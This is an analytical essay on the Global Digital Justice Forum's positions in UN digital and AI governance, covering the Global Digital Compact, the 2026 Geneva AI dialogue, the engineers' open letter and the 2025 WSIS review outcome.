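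1. end the extraction of labour, data and natural resources for AI at the expense of the South;
2. apply common but differentiated responsibilities to international cooperation on AI;
3. suspend the sale and use of high-risk systems, and adopt a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations;
4. recognise "development sovereignty" in the rules on cross-border data flows;
5. build a public computing facility along the lines of a CERN for AI.

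To support their case, the coalitions claim that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. The panel similarly attributes 75% of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers to the US and 15% to China. This concentration helps explain the demand for public computing, but it does not show that public centres could provide an affordable alternative.

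The coalitions included autonomous weapons among the systems they wanted suspended. This demand was always outside the dialogue's powers, because the General Assembly's resolution limits both the dialogue and the panel to non-military matters.

### Geneva, July 2026

Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes it as the first international AI forum to bring all 193 UN member states together with companies and civil society. In practice, 163 countries sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 3,000 people took part, from governments and over 1,000 other organisations.

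Human rights, transparency and human oversight formed one of the four discussion themes. eTrade for all reported that panellists called for "concrete obligations, safeguards and red lines". The outcome was milder in the co-chairs' summary, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, published by the UN's digital office (ODET). The co-chairs identify four areas of "emerging convergence": the promise of AI for development, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. They conclude that respect for human rights, and the protection of children in particular, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". None of the four areas includes a ban, a moratorium or the precautionary approach. The co-chairs do stress, as the forum had long done, that countries need the capacity to develop AI as well as access to it.

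On 31 July, the forum and four other civil society coalitions assessed the dialogue in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called it "an important start" and commended the co-chairs, but found that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented, that discussion of human rights was uneven across the themes, and that civil society had few chances to engage directly with governments. Among other things, they asked for the summary to list uses of AI for which prohibition or suspension is appropriate, such as mass biometric surveillance and harmful social scoring.

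The forum's language about AI companies clearly hardened between 2024 and July 2026. Gurumurthy and Chami had described the compact as imperfect but said civil society should use it, whereas the joint statement rejects the legitimacy of the whole AI order. The forum's demands changed less, because it had already asked for binding rules in 2023. It also had not given up on the UN bodies. The joint statement is addressed to the dialogue, and the assessment three weeks later is almost courteous. Other coalitions helped write both texts, which may account for some of the difference in tone. The simplest explanation is that the forum condemned the companies and the previous AI summits but still saw the UN as a place where poorer countries could change the rules.

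The next opportunity is the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Its co-chairs will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, which will inform the review of the compact. The co-chairs must take account of contributions from other stakeholders, but the resolution gives those stakeholders no vote on the result.

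## Who should make digital rules: the forum and those who judged the compact differently

People have argued since the WSIS about whether governments alone should decide, as they do at the AI dialogue. At the summit's second phase, in Tunis in 2005, governments endorsed multistakeholder governance of the internet. They also promised "enhanced cooperation", in which governments would develop public policy for the internet on an equal footing with one another, but they never agreed on how. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), an annual UN meeting that came out of the same summit, is open to all stakeholders and has no power to make rules.

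The Global Digital Justice Forum supports an equal footing among governments, but not between governments and companies.

### The engineers' letter and the forum's reply

On 1 July 2024 nearly forty internet engineers and policy specialists sent *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024) to Guterres and his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. The signatories, all writing in a personal capacity, included Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and Vint Cerf, one of the internet's early designers. They argued that the internet has no centre of control because it consists of many separate networks, each of which joins for its own reasons. Voluntary bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force write the common technical standards by open discussion and consensus. The signatories feared that governments could read some proposals for the compact as a mandate for "more centralized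 governance", which they thought would damage the internet and the world's economies. They also complained that states were negotiating largely among themselves.

There is good reason to keep governments away from technical standards. If a UN committee had to approve each new protocol, a state that relies on surveillance could block one that protects users' privacy. But neither the engineers' letter nor the accompanying *Press Release* (2024) identifies the passages that worried them. The engineers also accepted that technical design alone cannot deal with abuse, misinformation or inequality, and that governments have to be involved.

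In its rejoinder of 15 August, the Global Digital Justice Forum called the fear of a government takeover "both misplaced and alarmist". On centralisation, it quoted the promise in paragraph 6 of Rev 3 to work with other stakeholders. It agreed with the engineers that consultation should have gone much deeper. The forum argued that states have a duty to guarantee everyone's right to take part in the digital economy, and that markets had failed to do so, with "half the world still offline". The engineers praised the bottom-up model, but the forum called it an aspiration. It said that internet governance had in practice been neither fully inclusive nor representative, and that a few large companies had captured the market for platforms.

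The quotation from Rev 3 is weaker evidence than the forum suggests, because that draft came ten days after the letter and so cannot show that the engineers misread the text they had. The figure for people offline was also too high. Speaking for the forum at a UN consultation in June 2025, Chami (2025) put it at one third.

The point about platforms is stronger, because a network with no technical centre can still have very concentrated services. Anyone may run an email server, but a few companies handle most people's mail. This does not answer the engineers' concern about who writes the protocols. But they were defending technical standards, while the forum was talking mainly about markets and public services, so both could be right.

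On 19 August, according to Bot Populi's *The imperatives of digital governance today* (2024), Cerf and Carol Roach wrote to the diplomats leading the negotiations to endorse Rev 3 and its main proposals on internet governance. The magazine describes this as backtracking, but Cerf may not have changed his position, because he was now writing as chair of the IGF's Leadership Panel and about a newer draft than the one the engineers had criticised.

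### The case against open-ended talks

Bot Populi's September 2024 critique of Rev 4 makes the fullest case against what it calls "laissez-faire multistakeholderism". Under this approach, nobody has settled who is entitled to take part in a given decision or how to resolve conflicts between participants' interests. A large company can send specialists to every meeting, while a union of data labellers may not be able to afford one. Bot Populi argues that adding up the participants' interests does not produce a decision in the public interest.

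As evidence, it points to two working groups on enhanced cooperation that ended without consensus. It also cites the policy issues that a UN working group said in 2005 needed international attention, including data protection and consumer rights, to which governments still have no effective common response. More than 21 global multistakeholder initiatives on digital policy have started since 2000, and Bot Populi says powerful countries and companies have dominated them. It adds that without agreed rules, powerful states can choose the venue that suits them. The US long treated data governance as a matter for trade negotiations, then reversed its position in late 2023.

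The forum's members accept companies in some discussions, but want each participant's role to depend on the issue, a principle they take from NETmundial, a 2014 multistakeholder conference. A network operator's knowledge is essential for deciding how to route traffic, but it gives the operator no special claim to decide its own taxes. Roberto Bissio of Social Watch, a founding member of the forum, thinks technology companies should have at least the responsibilities of a sweet manufacturer. The US bans chocolate eggs with toys inside because children might choke, and trade rules allow the ban, yet governments that try to restrain social media or AI services face threats of lawsuits.

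This evidence shows that decades of talks have produced few rules, but it is weaker evidence of why. In its October 2025 comments on the WSIS review, the Global Digital Justice Forum noted that the private sector made up 40% of those attending that year's UN conference on financing for development, which then favoured private investment. But governments negotiated the outcome, and they had relied on private finance since 2015, so they might have favoured private investment even if no companies had attended.

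### Verdicts on the adopted text

The Internet Society, which campaigns for an open internet and supports the technical community, was disappointed for nearly the opposite reason. Two days after the compact's adoption, Gaballa (2024) complained in *Looking Beyond the Global Digital Compact* that negotiators had weakened the multistakeholder language and included "enhanced cooperation", a term with no universally recognised definition. People outside government had also struggled to see the drafts. Gaballa found stakeholders' roles in carrying out the compact unclear. The forum made the same complaint, but it wanted clearer roles to limit companies' influence.

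Konstantinos Komaitis of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had signed the engineers' letter. In the reactions that Hendrix collected in October 2024, he called the compact weak on human rights, internet governance and connectivity, and said that governments had tried to do "too much too fast". He said the new bodies would move debate about the internet "deeper into the UN machine", where other stakeholders might lose their place. He also observed that China and the G77, the main bloc of developing countries, had jointly pushed for a more state-driven approach.

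Human rights groups were warmer towards the compact. Twenty-two organisations and two individuals, one of them Komaitis, signed the joint statement in ARTICLE 19's *Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*. They welcomed the application of human rights law to digital technology, the recognition of the multistakeholder model and the support for the IGF. But they said that supporting the compact's implementation did not mean endorsing how governments had negotiated it. They also found some of the wording weaker than existing UN texts. For example, governments promised to "refrain from" internet shutdowns, where some earlier resolutions condemn them. A government could therefore cite the compact to justify a lower standard than the UN already had.

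Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa saw a "significant erosion" of the principles of equity and redress, and of commitments to fund anything beyond AI. Gillwald still called it "perhaps a triumph" that divided governments had agreed on anything, and considered the compact the only hope of mobilising cooperation against digital inequality. Gillwald reasoned that universal rules do not help everyone equally. For example, a start-up in Lagos and a company in California may have the same right to sell an AI service, but only the Californian company has the data and computers to build a good one. Gillwald therefore argued that regulation must deliberately favour local firms and researchers whom the market has left behind. This view is close to that of Gurumurthy and Chami, and is not fully independent of the forum, because Bot Populi had introduced Gillwald as a member in August.

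At least three other groups connected with the forum signed the joint statement: the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), Derechos Digitales and Global Partners Digital. All three were answering a UN survey as forum members by February 2025, but they may not have been members when they signed. Neither IT for Change nor any of the other fourteen organisations the forum named in 2023 signed. Some may not have been invited, so their absence does not prove they disagreed.

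The signatures suggest that the forum contains two traditions. Its digital rights groups could welcome the multistakeholder model, while its secretariat blamed it for the power of large companies. They could work together because both wanted stronger duties for companies and more attention to environmental harm. The two camps outside the coalition were also connected. Mallory Knodel signed the engineers' letter while chief technology officer of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), according to CDT's *CTO Mallory Knodel Joins Letter*, and the centre later signed the joint statement. A year after the letter, Knodel was listed as a speaker at a forum event.

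### Where the sides part

All sides accept that governments have some role, but they disagree about who should decide when consultation ends without agreement. The forum would leave the decision to governments, while the engineers would insist on consensus among all participants, at least for technical matters. The Tunis Agenda's apparent compromise is to exclude day-to-day technical operations from enhanced cooperation, but only those that do not affect public policy, and many do. Designing a protocol to hide which websites people visit, for example, is technical work, but police investigations and parental filters may depend on that information.

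Comparing government and multistakeholder rules on the same problem, such as data protection, would be one way to test the two approaches. If the forum is right, government rules should impose more costs on large companies and give users better remedies. The comparison would also have to include how often governments used their rules against critics. Rebecca MacKinnon of the Wikimedia Foundation warned in Hendrix's collection that some states with an interest in top-down governance do not protect civil society at home.

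ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories feared that the new UN bodies would duplicate or delegitimise the WSIS and the IGF, while the forum thought that older institutions had left a gap. Duplication would show up in attendance and budgets, for instance if small delegations skipped the IGF for the AI dialogue or donors moved their money. So far the AI panel has the better claim to be new, since the IGF does not produce scientific assessments. The AI dialogue is harder to distinguish from the IGF because both are large meetings that make no binding decisions.

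Whether a non-binding text can restrain companies is also partly a factual question. Jan Rydzak of the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks companies on their social performance, counted ten appeals to technology companies in the compact. He found most of them laudable but objected to the one that invites companies to help write their own accountability frameworks. He thought campaigners could use the others to press companies. A telephone operator could also cite the compact's promise on shutdowns when a government ordered it to cut people off.

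Lauren Compere of the investment firm Boston Common made a similar case for shareholders. Her firm belonged to a group of 50 investors that had questioned 75 companies about ethical AI, and she expected a global framework to strengthen their demands. She compared the compact with the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights and with the Paris Agreement on climate. The compact is closer to the guiding principles because, unlike the Paris Agreement, neither is a treaty.

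Barbora Bukovská of ARTICLE 19 doubted that a non-binding agreement would make companies comply. Neither Rydzak nor Compere could yet point to a company that had changed its behaviour, because the compact was two weeks old. Good evidence would be a specific change rather than a company's general statement of support. For example, an operator might cite the compact when refusing a shutdown order, or a company might publish a human rights assessment after investors used the text to demand one.

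### The WSIS review of 2025

The WSIS review gave the forum its main chance to reopen these questions. In spring 2025 it issued a call to action with four agendas: human rights suited to digital life, the internet as a shared means of communication, a fairer international economy and a sustainable digital transition. The forum argued for a government role but also criticised state power, condemning a digital order dictated by "corporate greed and state control". More than 70 organisations and individuals endorsed the call at first, and over 100 had done so by the forum's session at a WSIS event in July. The programme from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists Knodel among the speakers.

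In its October comments on the first draft, the forum asked governments to recognise enhanced cooperation as a process distinct from the IGF and to discuss it every year at the CSTD. It also wanted the review to state that stakeholders' roles should vary with the issue.

Governments adopted the result by consensus on 17 December 2025, in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). They made the IGF a permanent UN forum, having previously renewed its mandate for five or ten years at a time. Permanent status also meets part of the Global Digital Justice Forum's criticism, because Bot Populi had argued that voluntary funding could not secure a fair place for developing countries. According to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025), the UN Secretariat estimated that the department hosting the IGF would need about $1.27 million and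 six posts for the extra work under the resolution, if the UN had the cash. Governments left the IGF's long-term funding to a later proposal from the Secretary-General.

The forum got little of what it wanted on enhanced cooperation. Governments repeated that internet governance should follow the agreements of 2003 and 2005, and recalled the work of an earlier group on the subject, but created no separate process. They did ask the IGF to establish a dialogue among governments, with all stakeholders taking part. The UN General Assembly draft of 13 December, four days earlier, had called this a "segment" of the IGF. Both versions place talks between governments inside the IGF, while the forum wanted to keep them separate from it.

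The forum did better on general principles. The adopted text reaffirms the sovereign equality of states and calls for efforts to tackle concentrations of market power. It also refers to stakeholders' "respective roles and responsibilities", a phrase that was not in the first draft of that paragraph. Other participants wanted some of this too, and Saudi Arabia, for example, also stressed the role of governments. The forum's main idea for limiting corporate influence was to tie stakeholders' roles to particular issues, but the text does not do this.

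Governments also declined to add action lines on human rights or gender, but asked for attention to both subjects across the existing ones. The forum had proposed a task force on financing that included experts in public finance and fiscal justice. Governments agreed to a task force to assess gaps in funding, but still recommended blended finance for affordable internet access. Dahl-Jensen, in *A strategic window for digital justice*, written for the forum member WACC, sees the task force as an opening, because the experts who define a funding gap can influence which remedies governments later consider. They may have that influence, but the assessment does not commit anyone to provide the money.

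Komaitis asked in 2024 whether the compact would absorb the WSIS review, but it did not. Dahl-Jensen notes that the review left the WSIS structures unchanged and ranked neither agreement above the other. Governments requested a joint plan for carrying out both, for the CSTD to consider in 2026. Israel Rosas of the Internet Society called the result "a significant victory" in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (2025).

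At the adoption session, IT for Change described a worker in India who folds towels hundreds of times a day with a camera strapped to their head to produce AI training data. It called for an international "AI constitution" and a levy on technology companies. The US supported multistakeholder governance but opposed any standard that would legitimise international governance of the internet, as well as the references to the compact.

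Iran made almost the same complaint as the forum, that the text treated the IGF as a substitute for enhanced cooperation. It also rejected the section on human rights and said it was not bound by anything contrary to its national laws and values, including the paragraph against internet shutdowns. The forum wants stronger human rights commitments, but Iran would have a vote in a process led by governments and the forum would not.
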